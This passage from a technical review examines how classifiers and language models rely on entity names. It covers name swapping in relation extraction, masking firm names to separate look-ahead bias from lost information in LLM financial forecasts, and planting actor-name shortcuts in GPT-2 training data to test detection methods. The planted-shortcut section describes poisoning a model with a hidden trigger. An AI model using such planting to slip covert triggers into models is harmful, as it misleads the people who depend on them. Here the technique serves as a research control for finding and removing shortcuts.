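| Data and model | Ordinary training | Typed placeholders | Causal method | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, LUKE | 71.1 / 63.8 | 63.6 / 61.7 | 68.6 / 64.8 | 70.4 / 66.5 |
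| TACRED, RoBERTa | 70.8 / 61.5 | 62.0 / 60.6 | 70.5 / 67.5 | 70.7 / 67.2 |
| REFinD, LUKE | 75.0 / 73.4 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 74.5 / 73.8 | 75.4 / 74.8 |
| REFinD, RoBERTa | 75.1 / 72.7 | 70.4 / 71.2 | 74.9 / 73.7 | 75.4 / 74.4 |
| BioRED, LUKE | 56.9 / 51.8 | 53.2 / 40.2 | 58.3 / 53.4 | 61.2 / 58.7 |
| BioRED, RoBERTa | 57.7 / 47.9 | 55.2 / 45.7 | 57.3 / 52.5 | 63.0 / 52.5 |

The variational method improves every swapped score over ordinary training and lowers scores on ordinary data by at most 0.7 points. With RoBERTa on TACRED, it scores 0.3 points below the causal method after the swap. On BioRED, it raises RoBERTa's ordinary and swapped scores but leaves a slightly wider gap between them.

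The typed placeholders also help check the swaps. A classifier that reads only types should get the same text before and after a swap, so its score should hardly change. The changes are small on REFinD and TACRED, but on BioRED, LUKE loses 13 points and RoBERTa loses 9.5. Either the swapped BioRED test differs in something besides the names, or the placeholders did not replace every name. The other BioRED results after the swap are therefore doubtful too.

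Mensah and colleagues also interpret σ² as a measure of how much the classifier relies on context, with low values meaning that it relies on the entity. They describe a wide distribution as a sign that the model knows little about an entity, so new names should raise σ². Yet when names were swapped for new ones, the share of REFinD examples with the lowest variance rose from 4.6 to 13.2 per cent for LUKE. Swapping names would be a safer way to measure reliance than using σ².

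### Large language models

The variational method changes a model's internal numbers, and Mensah and colleagues say it does not easily extend to large language models. Swapping names needs only the text. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three example documents with their relations and asked it to find the relations in others. Its F1 fell from 32.4 per cent with the original names to 23.1 with new ones, and the best specialised classifier's fell from 79.3 to 57.0, so both lost nearly 30 per cent of their score. GPT-4 Turbo had only three examples to learn links between names and relations from, so its drop more likely came from knowledge it gained in pretraining.

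They then added renamed copies of the examples and told the model to base its answers on the context. This raised the scores to 34.3 and 25.1 per cent, but the gap between them stayed at about 9 points.

Training a language model on one collection can also make it worse on another. Arzt and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on NYT, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.87. On TACRED examples with the same relations, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.58 without that training. Names may be part of the reason, but the wording and labelling rules also differed between the two collections.

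Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on relations that have an opposite, such as "child" and "father". The models chose between the relation, its opposite and an unrelated one. The sentences contained the original names, invented names, or the placeholders XXX and YYY. Without descriptions of the relations, the models averaged 42.5 per cent on sentences from the FewRel collection with original names, 39.6 with invented names and 37.7 with placeholders. On sentences from a second collection, TekGen, the averages were 55.2, 55.0 and 52.8, and neither difference from the original names was statistically significant.

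Individual results vary far more than these averages. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 69.6 to 14.4 per cent with invented names but only to 53.4 with placeholders. The loss of familiar names cannot easily explain this difference, since both changes remove them. In another setting, Flan-T5 XL improved from 40.2 to 49.3 per cent with placeholders. Efeoglu and Paschke warn that their results are not direct evidence of memorisation. They did not check how many names their software had left unchanged, or whether a new name made "father" or "mother" less plausible.

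Some of the low scores may also reflect the answer key more than the models. One question asks for the relation from Aage to his father, Niels Bohr, and the key lists "child" as the answer. But the description given to the models defines "child" as a relation in which the subject has the object as a child. If Aage is the subject, the right answer is "father". A model that follows the description would lose points on such questions whatever names they used.

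Outside relation extraction, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on general benchmarks with and without the entities' names. Hiding names noticeably lowered scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but made little difference on MuSR, a reasoning test whose texts mention many more entities. The size of the drop did not correlate significantly with the number of entities in a text, so each task has to be tested rather than judged by how many names it contains.

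## Bias removed or information lost: masking company names in financial text

When Meng and colleagues renamed the entities in their documents, GPT-4 Turbo probably did worse because it had learned about the original ones in pretraining. In finance, what a model has learned can include the outcome it is being used to predict. Researchers ask a language model whether a news item is good or bad for a firm, then run a backtest, which calculates what trading on the model's answers would have earned in the past. If the news predates the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), the answers may reflect how the firm fared afterwards. Many researchers therefore mask the firm's name. If the predictions then get worse, masking may have removed either this hindsight or context needed to interpret the news.

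### Look-ahead bias and the distraction effect

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) illustrates the problem with the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. If a model's training data included poor results for that quarter, the model may still label the headline bad. This is look-ahead bias, the use of specific information about what happened right after the news. If the training data showed only that Google did well in 2019 overall, the model may label the headline good. Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect, a term that covers every way a firm's name changes the answer other than look-ahead bias.

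Look-ahead bias makes a backtest look better than real trading would have been. The distraction effect can help or harm, and it can also occur with news from after the cutoff. If masking hides the firm completely,

result with the name − result without it = look-ahead bias + distraction effect.

Useful background knowledge therefore counts as a positive distraction effect, despite the term. A single comparison gives only the sum of the two effects. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the sentiment scores of sentences such as "We expect Nomura HD's performance to remain firm" with and without the company name, and treats the difference as company-specific bias. But the difference alone doesn't show that the score with the name is the wrong one.

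### Trading on masked headlines

Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, judge whether headlines were good, bad or uncertain for a firm's stock. They simulated a strategy, without trading costs, that bought stocks with good news, bet against those with bad news, and held each position for about a day. In the masked version, they replaced the names of the firm and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah", including "Xbox" in headlines about Microsoft.

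They used 129,431 web headlines about 6,723 firms and 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 firms, most of them much larger. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
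| Web | after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, masking raised the daily return by 5.9 and 3.1 basis points. (Glasserman and Lin give the second difference as 4.37, but they subtracted the standard deviations instead of the means.) Look-ahead bias should have given the original headlines higher returns, so they conclude that the distraction effect lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them.

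In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 judged the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal" to be bad for Allergan, but good once the name was removed. Allergan's stock rose 6 per cent straight away, then fell 15 per cent when the deal failed six months later. If GPT-3.5's first judgment drew on the later failure, that information led to the wrong one-day trade.

After the cutoff, neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. Glasserman and Lin take this to suggest that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, but it does not show that the effect shrank. The Thomson Reuters difference doubled to 6.2 basis points, and it lost significance largely because this period had only 314 trading days, compared with 1,695 before the cutoff.

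They also report that masking helped more for large firms, but the evidence is indirect. When they used the scores to predict returns in a regression, masking raised the coefficient from 15.7 to 20.9 on the Thomson Reuters headlines. On the web headlines it rose only from 45.9 to 49.3, and the change was not significant. The Thomson Reuters headlines cover larger firms, but they also come from a different source. Within the web collection, GPT-3.5 gave more definite opinions about larger firms, but this doesn't show that masking improved those opinions.

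They attribute the harm to overconfidence. On the Thomson Reuters headlines before the cutoff, the original version lost 138 basis points on average when it was wrong and the masked version was neutral, while the masked version lost 91 when it was wrong and the original was neutral. However, when the masked version was neutral, the original was right about as often as it was wrong, and it gained 141 basis points when it was right. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so overconfidence can explain little of the difference in returns.

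### Hiding more than the name

Replacing one name often leaves the firm easy to guess. Glasserman and Lin masked only the firm in question, so a headline about the chip maker Xilinx became "AMD's Stock Sinks, Blahblahblah Soars After WSJ Report Of Advanced Merger Talks". *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives a subtler example from an earnings call, where managers present results to investors. The company and its executives were masked, but the text still contained an announcement of a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Many language models can identify the company as AMD from the combination of these details.

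Engelberg, Manela and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, entity neutering, in 2025. A language model first masks all the words that might identify the firm. A second model then tries to name the firm. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text to remove revealing phrases. The two models repeat this until the second can no longer name the firm.

Engelberg and colleagues applied the method to more than 500,000 financial news articles. ChatGPT and other models then identified the firm no more often than by chance. Where the models did not identify the firm, the sentiment of the original article matched that of the neutered version more than 90 per cent of the time, and the two predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

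### Can a model still recognise the firm?

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that neutering often fails on longer texts. They neutered chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls and asked GPT-4o for the firm, quarter and year. It named the firm in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. One statement, stripped of names, dates and figures, still mentioned production bottlenecks, a retail division and design centres, and GPT-4o correctly identified it as the furniture maker Ethan Allen's from the first quarter of 2018.

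Two other studies measured recognition. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) masked complete earnings calls in two ways. The first used spaCy, a program that finds names, dates and numbers, and replaced what it found with numbered placeholders. The second was entity neutering, limited to three rounds. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) asked models to choose which of four firms the masked news was about.

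| Study | Masked text | Firm identified |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Complete calls, spaCy placeholders | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Complete calls, neutered | 9% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening statements, neutered, large firms | 66% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening statements, neutered, small firms | 31% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | At least ten neutered headlines from one month, largest tenth of firms | 56% |
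| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | One neutered headline, largest tenth of firms | 8% |
| *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* | Masked news, four candidates, commercial models | 62–74% |

The amount of text explains much of the disagreement. A single headline about a routine share sale could come from almost any firm, while ten headlines or a long statement contain many clues. For single headlines, Lopez-Lira and colleagues find that GPT-4o names the right firm 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 1.4 per cent expected from picking one of the 71 firms at random. But always naming the firm with the most headlines would be right 7.0 per cent of the time, so their result on short texts is close to that of Engelberg and colleagues.

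*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* deals with the same problem by choosing candidates with similar amounts of news. A guess based only on news activity would be right 28 per cent of the time with these candidates, compared with 36 per cent with random ones.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both in the neutering procedure and in the final test, which partly accounts for the low recognition rate of 9 per cent. Another model or prompt might recognise more firms.

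The form of the replacement also affects recognition. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to identify a masked person in a court judgment from ten candidates. The model was right 34 per cent of the time with typed placeholders and 11 per cent with substitute names, where chance would give 10 per cent. They suggest that the model can still recall the person when it sees a placeholder, but that a false name misleads it. On medical reports that are not public, recognition was close to chance with both.

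Greve and Sablica apply a similar idea to earnings calls by swapping details between similar passages from different firms. For example, a swap might move AMD's analyst day to Texas in late March. The swaps made it much harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the firms, but they also introduced false statements, which could matter if the task depends on dates or places.

### What recognition proves

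Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if the model would give the same answer had its training stopped at the date of the text. A model can recognise Apple in a masked text and still give that same answer, so recognising the firm does not prove, as they argue it does, that the task is not future-invariant. In their own data, GPT-4o identified the firm for 21 per cent of the monthly headline groups from before its training cutoff and 29 per cent of those from after it, when its training data could not have covered later events.

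Their warning that a failed recognition test proves little is better supported. A different question may draw out knowledge that the test missed, and the model may not need the name at all. After neutering, GPT-4o-mini still identified the industry for 44 per cent of Wu and colleagues' calls. A model that recognizes that a text is about an American bank in 2007 can predict trouble without knowing which bank.

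Removing more detail also removes useful information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a smartphone maker that reports weak demand in China in late 2018. The description points to Apple, but "a company reported weak demand" is too vague to support a useful forecast.

They also tried reducing each headline to a general statement of its economic effect before masking it. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a sentence about a firm gaining customers in an unnamed place. From such sentences, GPT-4o predicted whether the stock would rise or fall with 51 to 58 per cent accuracy for seven large technology firms. It recognised Apple 46 per cent of the time and Nvidia 0.6 per cent of the time, yet its predictions were 55 per cent accurate for both. GPT-4o evidently did not need to recognise the firm to reach that accuracy, though other forms of hindsight may have contributed.

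### Texts from after the cutoff

A model cannot have learned about events after its training data end. Wu and colleagues therefore compared raw and masked texts from after that cutoff, where any accuracy lost to masking cannot come from removing hindsight. Splitting by date keeps the model from using outcomes it saw in pretraining, much as an entity-disjoint split keeps it from using names it saw in the training set, but the model may still have learned the firm's earlier history.

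Let R be the model's score for the raw text and A its score for the masked text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

A = ρR + u,

where u is the part of the masked score that is uncorrelated with the raw one. Wu and colleagues interpret ρR as what remains of the original assessment and u as distortion caused by masking. With ρ = 0.9, u makes up 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the variance of A.

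They then assume that the masked score contains no useful information beyond the raw one. For an outcome Y, this means

Y = μ + βR + ε,

where μ is a constant and ε is unpredictable from either score. A regression of Y on A alone should then give a coefficient of ρβ, which is smaller than β. A regression on both scores should give β for R and zero for A. If masking instead removed a harmful distraction, A should keep a positive coefficient next to R.

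Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. For each call, GPT-4o-mini, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the firm's credit rating within twelve months. The table shows how many percentage points the actual downgrade rate rose for each standard deviation increase in that estimate, with the firm's finances, industry and quarter held constant.

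| Masking | Masked score alone | Masked score, with raw score included | Raw score in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy placeholders | 4.7 | −1.2 | 7.3 |
| Entity neutering | 4.9 | −0.7 | 6.8 |

The raw score alone had a coefficient of 6.1. Neither negative coefficient differs significantly from zero, so the masked scores added nothing detectable to the raw score.

This conclusion depends on the stated cutoff being right. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found some support for that date when they asked GPT-4o, which has the same cutoff, to date sets of front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its average error was about 10 days for headlines before the cutoff and 415 days for later ones.

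The result was less clear for other models and tasks. With GPT-4o, the masked score's coefficient was 2.5 points and almost significant when the raw score was also included. For stock returns after earnings calls, the scores had similar coefficients when used separately, 2.49 for raw text and 2.33 for either masked version. Both masked scores remained significant when Wu and colleagues included the raw one, so the assumption that the raw score contains everything useful fails for returns. Masking may have removed some distraction, or two imperfect scores may have averaged out some of each other's errors.

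On 52,716 news headlines, raw and masked sentiment explained returns almost equally well when used separately. This agrees with what Engelberg and colleagues found for news articles. Masking seems to do more harm when judging a firm's credit risk from a long call than when judging whether a headline is good news.

### Looking for hindsight before the cutoff

Wu and colleagues also added calls from the year before the cutoff. If GPT-4o-mini had memorized downgrades, its raw score should predict them better in that year. The coefficient was 0.5 points lower, though not significantly, and they conclude there is little evidence of look-ahead bias.

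The estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect of hindsight. Its t-value of −0.31 implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −3.7 to 2.7. Hindsight could have added up to 2.7 points, nearly twice the 1.4 points that the spaCy masking removed after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn about this problem when researchers use small post-cutoff samples to check earlier results.

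Timing also weakens the test. For a call in August 2023, most of the following twelve months lay beyond the cutoff, so GPT-4o-mini's training data could not have covered most of the downgrades. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with downgrades within three months and again found no sign of hindsight. All three scores predicted stock returns significantly worse before the cutoff than after it. Their statistical model does not allow for this, so they treat the test as uninformative for returns.

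### What masking took away

Wu and colleagues tested which words mattered by restoring one category of entity at a time and keeping the other three masked. The coefficient was 6.1 points for the raw score and 4.7 for the fully masked score. Restoring either numbers and dates or people and organisations raised it from 4.7 to 5.8. Restoring places raised it only to 4.9, and restoring everything else, such as products and laws, raised it to 5.1.

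Restoring names recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 lost points, and restoring numbers recovered the same amount, which suggests that names and numbers give the model overlapping information. But they are also the most common entities, so restoring either leaves more of the text readable. A control that restored as many randomly chosen entities would show whether the category matters. Keeping numbers and hiding names looks like a good compromise, although an exact revenue figure or date can also identify a firm.

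Wu and colleagues then examined how masking changed the assessments. For each of ten factors in S&P's rating method, such as liquidity, GPT-4o-mini gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it. Masking sometimes led the model to quote a different passage or none, which they call evidence displacement. In other cases, the model quoted the same passage but gave a different score, which they call interpretive distortion.

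Masking often displaced quotes even where their number barely changed. For the firm's competitive position, only 34 per cent of the original quotes remained after spaCy masking. Scores also tended to rise, by three to four percentage points for factors such as liquidity and capital structure, so the model generally rated masked firms as riskier.

Wu and colleagues built two hybrid scores to divide the loss between the two causes, one with only the quoted passages changed and one with only the readings changed. They ran a regression for each score and compared the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in downgrades that the regression explains, corrected for the number of variables. The raw and masked values below are theirs, but the two hybrid values are invented to show the calculation.

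| Score | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.2260 |
| Only the passages changed | 0.2230 |
| Only the readings changed | 0.2215 |
| Masked | 0.2180 |

Changing the passages accounts for 0.0030 of the loss if it comes first and 0.0035 if the readings have already changed. The average is 0.00325, or 41 per cent of the total loss of 0.008. Changing the readings accounts for 0.0045 or 0.0050, which averages to the other 59 per cent. Averaging over the possible orders like this is called a Shapley decomposition. The published shares for displacement and distortion are 40.6 and 59.4 per cent with spaCy, and 41.3 and 58.7 per cent with neutering.

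The shares are less precise than they look, because the total loss is so small that slight changes in any of the four regressions could shift them considerably. Quotes may also change between runs without any masking, and running the model twice on the raw text would show how often. As with GPT-4's lists of emotion triggers, a model can also quote a passage without having relied on it.

### An upper bound on bias?

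Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between results on raw and neutered text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that the difference also includes lost information. This objection alone doesn't refute the bound, because lost information would only make it too high.

The difference between the original and masked results is not an upper bound on look-ahead bias if the distraction effect is harmful. Before the cutoff, trading on Glasserman and Lin's original headlines earned 5.9 and 3.1 basis points less than trading on the masked ones. If these differences were upper bounds, look-ahead bias would have been negative, but Glasserman and Lin assume that it can only increase returns. Incomplete masking also makes the difference understate the bias. If hindsight adds 4 points to the original result and 3 to the masked one, the difference captures only 1 of the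 4 points.

Counting changed answers is safer, because helpful and harmful changes don't cancel out. If neutering were complete, nearly all the articles affected by hindsight would be among the fewer than 10 per cent whose sentiment changed. But Engelberg and colleagues calculated this share only for articles whose firm the models had failed to identify. Even a few changes could also matter a great deal if they coincided with large price movements.

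Wu and colleagues propose a measure for individual texts, the anonymisation gap:

gap = |A/ρ − R|.

After the cutoff, masked scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap between raw and masked scores was larger, which supports using the gap as a sign of lost information. In older texts, hindsight in the raw score would also widen the gap. A large gap therefore shows that masking changed the assessment, but not which assessment is better.

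Masking different kinds of information separately makes the result easier to interpret. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) studies changes in target prices, which are analysts' forecasts for a stock. It scores analysts' reports in four versions: unmasked, with the company masked, with the target price masked, and with both masked. Masking only the company would not be enough, because a report that announces a higher target price would still reveal the answer.

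Separating hindsight from lost information also requires comparing results before and after the cutoff. The gap between raw and masked results after the cutoff estimates the information lost, and any additional gap before it estimates the hindsight removed. In Wu and colleagues' downgrade regressions, the raw score's coefficient exceeded the spaCy-masked score's by 1.4 points after the cutoff and 1.8 before it. For neutered text, the differences were 1.1 and 1.6 points. The estimated hindsight removed is therefore only 0.4 or 0.5 points, but Wu and colleagues did not test these changes in the gap directly, so they may be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that names and numbers were equally useful in both periods, and it misses any hindsight that survived the masking.

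## Planting a known name shortcut to check the test

When masking a name leaves the score unchanged, either the classifier ignores the name or the test is too weak to detect that the classifier uses it. In ordinary data, nobody knows which is true. Researchers can create a case with a known answer, called a positive control in laboratory work, by planting a shortcut. They insert a name that goes with one label, train a classifier on the altered texts, and check whether their method finds the name.

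The control is useful only if the classifier has really learned the planted shortcut. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe how to verify this. They trained one classifier on the original texts and another on the same texts plus 20 per cent more, in which artificial words determined the label. They then tested both on new texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. The classifier trained with the planted words was right for at least 99.7 per cent of these texts in every experiment, while the other was right for 50 per cent, which is chance. On unaltered test texts, their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on average.

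### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted the names of real actors in their dataset ActorCorr, which contains two-sentence extracts from reviews on the film site IMDB. In a few training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with that of a "Good" actor, who appears only in positive reviews, or a "Bad" actor, who appears only in negative ones. They used four such pairs, including Morgan Freeman (Good) and Adam Sandler (Bad). Each new name matched the gender of the old one so that pronouns still fitted. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

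The test set has about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in per cent, averaged over several training runs, one for each pair of actors.

| Review | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09 | 96.78 | 54.30 |
| Negative | 69.91 | 33.43 | 87.41 |

Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the harm as the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC), the average accuracy lost when the misleading actor replaces the original one:

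ACAC = ½ [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] ≈ 33 points.

The shortcut was in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3 per cent. (The paper prints 0.03 per cent in one place. Its appendix counts reviews per shortcut, so there may have been 72 for each actor.)

These figures also show how easily a masking test could miss the shortcut. Suppose a random split puts the planted actors in 0.3 per cent of the test reviews, always with the expected label. The names raise accuracy on those reviews by about 15 points (the average of 12.69 and 17.50), which is a gain of 0.05 points over the whole test set. Masking every name would remove this gain, but the change would be too small to notice among the differences between training runs. The same shortcut lowers accuracy by 33 points on reviews where the name is misleading.

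### How often the name has to appear

The effect grows with the number of planted reviews, but not equally for every actor. The next table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-2 lost on negative reviews when the Good actor replaced the original one. The values are calculated from the accuracies that Eshuijs and colleagues report for each trained model.

| Good actor | 0.03% of training reviews | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
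|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman | −0.7 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 81.8 |
| Meryl Streep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| Tom Hanks | −0.5 | 0.1 | 41.0 | 70.3 |
| Cate Blanchett | 7.2 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 73.1 |

At 1 per cent, GPT-2 classified only about 4 per cent of these reviews correctly. At 0.1 per cent, two of the names had a clear effect and two had almost none. Each cell comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the variation. GPT-2 may also have learned something about the actors during pretraining. Eshuijs and colleagues say they chose the actors arbitrarily, but the experiment is worth repeating with the roles reversed, so that Sandler goes with praise and Freeman with criticism.

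They also varied the purity of the shortcut, which is the share of an actor's planted reviews that have the expected label. With a frequency of 0.1 per cent and a purity of 80 per cent, the misleading name still lowered the score by 4 points. At that frequency, an actor appeared in about 24 reviews, roughly 19 with the expected label and 5 with the opposite one.

### Tracing the name through the network

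GPT-2 processes a text in a series of layers. Each contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. Path patching is a way to find out which of these components carry the effect of the name:

1. Run GPT-2 on a positive review with the Bad actor and record the logit difference, which is its score for "negative" minus its score for "positive".
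2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and length, run GPT-2 again, and store the output of every component.
3. Return to the review with the Bad actor, replace one component's output with the stored one, and see how much the logit difference changes. Repeat this for each component.

If replacing a component's output changes the logit difference a lot, that component carries much of the name's effect. Researchers can also choose which later components receive the replaced output. This lets them first find the components that affect the answer directly, then the ones that act through those components.

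In 200 positive reviews, the largest direct effects came from a few attention heads in the last two layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads. The most important one attended more to the Bad actor's name than to random names. In the second round, the Label Heads depended mainly on the MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that MLPs retrieve features of the name at its own position, and the Label Heads then use them to push the answer towards a label.

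To check this account, they ran GPT-2 on reviews with a random name but inserted the Bad actor's signals along this route only. In positive reviews, the Bad actor's name lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 63.5 per cent. The inserted signals lowered it to 72.1 per cent, reproducing 57 per cent of the drop. In negative reviews, where the name helps, the signals reproduced 69 per cent of the gain. The rest of the effect must involve other components or routes.

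Switching off the Label Heads cut ACAC from 30 to 6 points and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than 1 point. But the remaining 6 points average 0.8 in positive reviews and 11.3 in negative ones, so the Good actor still caused GPT-2 to make considerably more errors on negative reviews. This is possibly because the search for the heads used the Bad actor. A separate search with the Good actor in negative reviews found a slightly different set. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

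The other trained models showed the same general pattern, though the heads differed. When the planted name was rarer, its effect was spread over more components, and the most important head no longer responded to it differently from random names. Path patching may therefore be least helpful for weak shortcuts, which are also the hardest to find with other methods.

### Do word-importance scores find the planted word?

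Path patching requires a suspected name to start from, but word-importance methods score the influence of every word in a text, so a researcher can look at the highest-scoring words. However, different methods give different answers. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, one method rates "eastwood" as the most important word in a film review, two rate it lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected a name shortcut would not know which method to trust.

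Bastings and colleagues used their planted words to compare the four methods:

- The gradient method measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in a word's vector.
- Gradient times input combines that response with the vector itself.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of steps from an uninformative input to the real one.
- LIME hides random sets of words, often thousands of times, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

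They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word that determined the label, a word that did so only when a second planted word was also present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. The table gives each method's precision, the share of its top-rated words that were planted, on IMDB reviews. Precision is measured over the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two words for the others.

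| Classifier and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
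| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient method worked best for BERT but often found only one of two planted words for the LSTM. On a dataset of toxic comments, its precision for the LSTM was 0.37 even with a single planted word. The gradient is a list of numbers, and the good results for BERT used its length as a vector. Averaging the numbers instead gave a precision below 0.5 in every case.

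LIME is a form of masking, so its results also depend on the placeholder. For BERT, the unknown-word token worked better than the mask token in almost every comparison. Hase and colleagues had found that the mask token preserved accuracy well, but a placeholder that preserves accuracy is not necessarily the best for finding shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

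Eshuijs and colleagues used what they had learned about the Label Heads to design another score, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads that push the answer most strongly towards one label. For each word, it then adds up over these heads

attention to the word × label difference in what the head would copy from it.

Suppose a head gives a name an attention of 0.5 and would copy information that raises the logit difference by 3. The name scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for this head. A word with an attention of 0.1, whose information would raise the logit difference by 1, scores 0.1.

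In ActorCorr, HTA and LIME separated the planted name from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. HTA and LIME had similar AUROC values, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. HTA also needs only one run of the network. However, this comparison covered only names already known to be planted or random. In a real search, a planted name must also be distinguished from every other word in the review.

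HTA can also be misleading about where the evidence comes from. In GPT-2, each position can contain information from all the words before it, so a full stop may get a high score because its position contains a summary of the sentence. In one unaltered review, the last part of "Tarantino" got the highest score, and Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that this may be a natural shortcut. Replacing the director's name would show whether the prediction depends on it.

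Later tests with other methods also gave mixed results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in images and found that attribution located it more reliably as the patch became more common in training. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) estimated how much a prediction depends on an image and how much on its text. Its method flagged every planted image shortcut but only 73.8 per cent of the planted text shortcuts, and raised no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut.

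In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared importance scores for internal features of GPT-2 with the effects of removing or strengthening those features. They found that a method's ability to rank features by importance needs to be tested separately from its ability to identify which way they push the answer. They also argue that agreement between attribution methods can't replace direct intervention. A high score for a name is therefore a reason to test the classifier by hiding or replacing that name, not proof that the classifier relies on it.

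### Penalising a link that changes

Planted names can also test methods meant to prevent shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues used ActorCorr to evaluate invariant risk minimisation (IRM). This method divides the training data into environments, such as different sources or periods, and penalises the classifier for using patterns whose link with the label differs between them. It minimises

sum over environments of [R + λ (dR/dw)²],

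where R is the average loss in an environment and w is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The derivative is taken at w = 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If larger or smaller scores would lower the loss in an environment, the derivative there is not zero and the classifier pays a penalty.

Suppose that a classifier reads only the actor's name. It gives a score of a in favour of the label that usually goes with that actor, which corresponds to a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If the name agrees with the label in a proportion π of the reviews, the derivative is

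a(p − π).

Let π be 1 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second, as in the ActorCorr experiment. With a = 2, p is 0.88, so the derivatives are −0.24 and 0.06. At λ = 100, the penalties add up to about 6.1, much more than the total loss of 0.55. Both derivatives are zero only if a = 0, which means the classifier ignores the name. By contrast, a sentiment word that is right 80 per cent of the time in both environments has no penalty at a = ln 4, or about 1.4, so the classifier can keep using it.

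In the experiment, 5 per cent of the training reviews contained Freeman or Sandler. Grunenwald and colleagues again trained only the last layer of a DistilBERT classifier, with ordinary training and with each of several penalties, using three seeds for each. Pooled accuracy covers reviews with the original, helpful and misleading names. The last two columns show by how many points the misleading actor lowered accuracy in each class.

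| Training | Pooled accuracy (%) | ACAC | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
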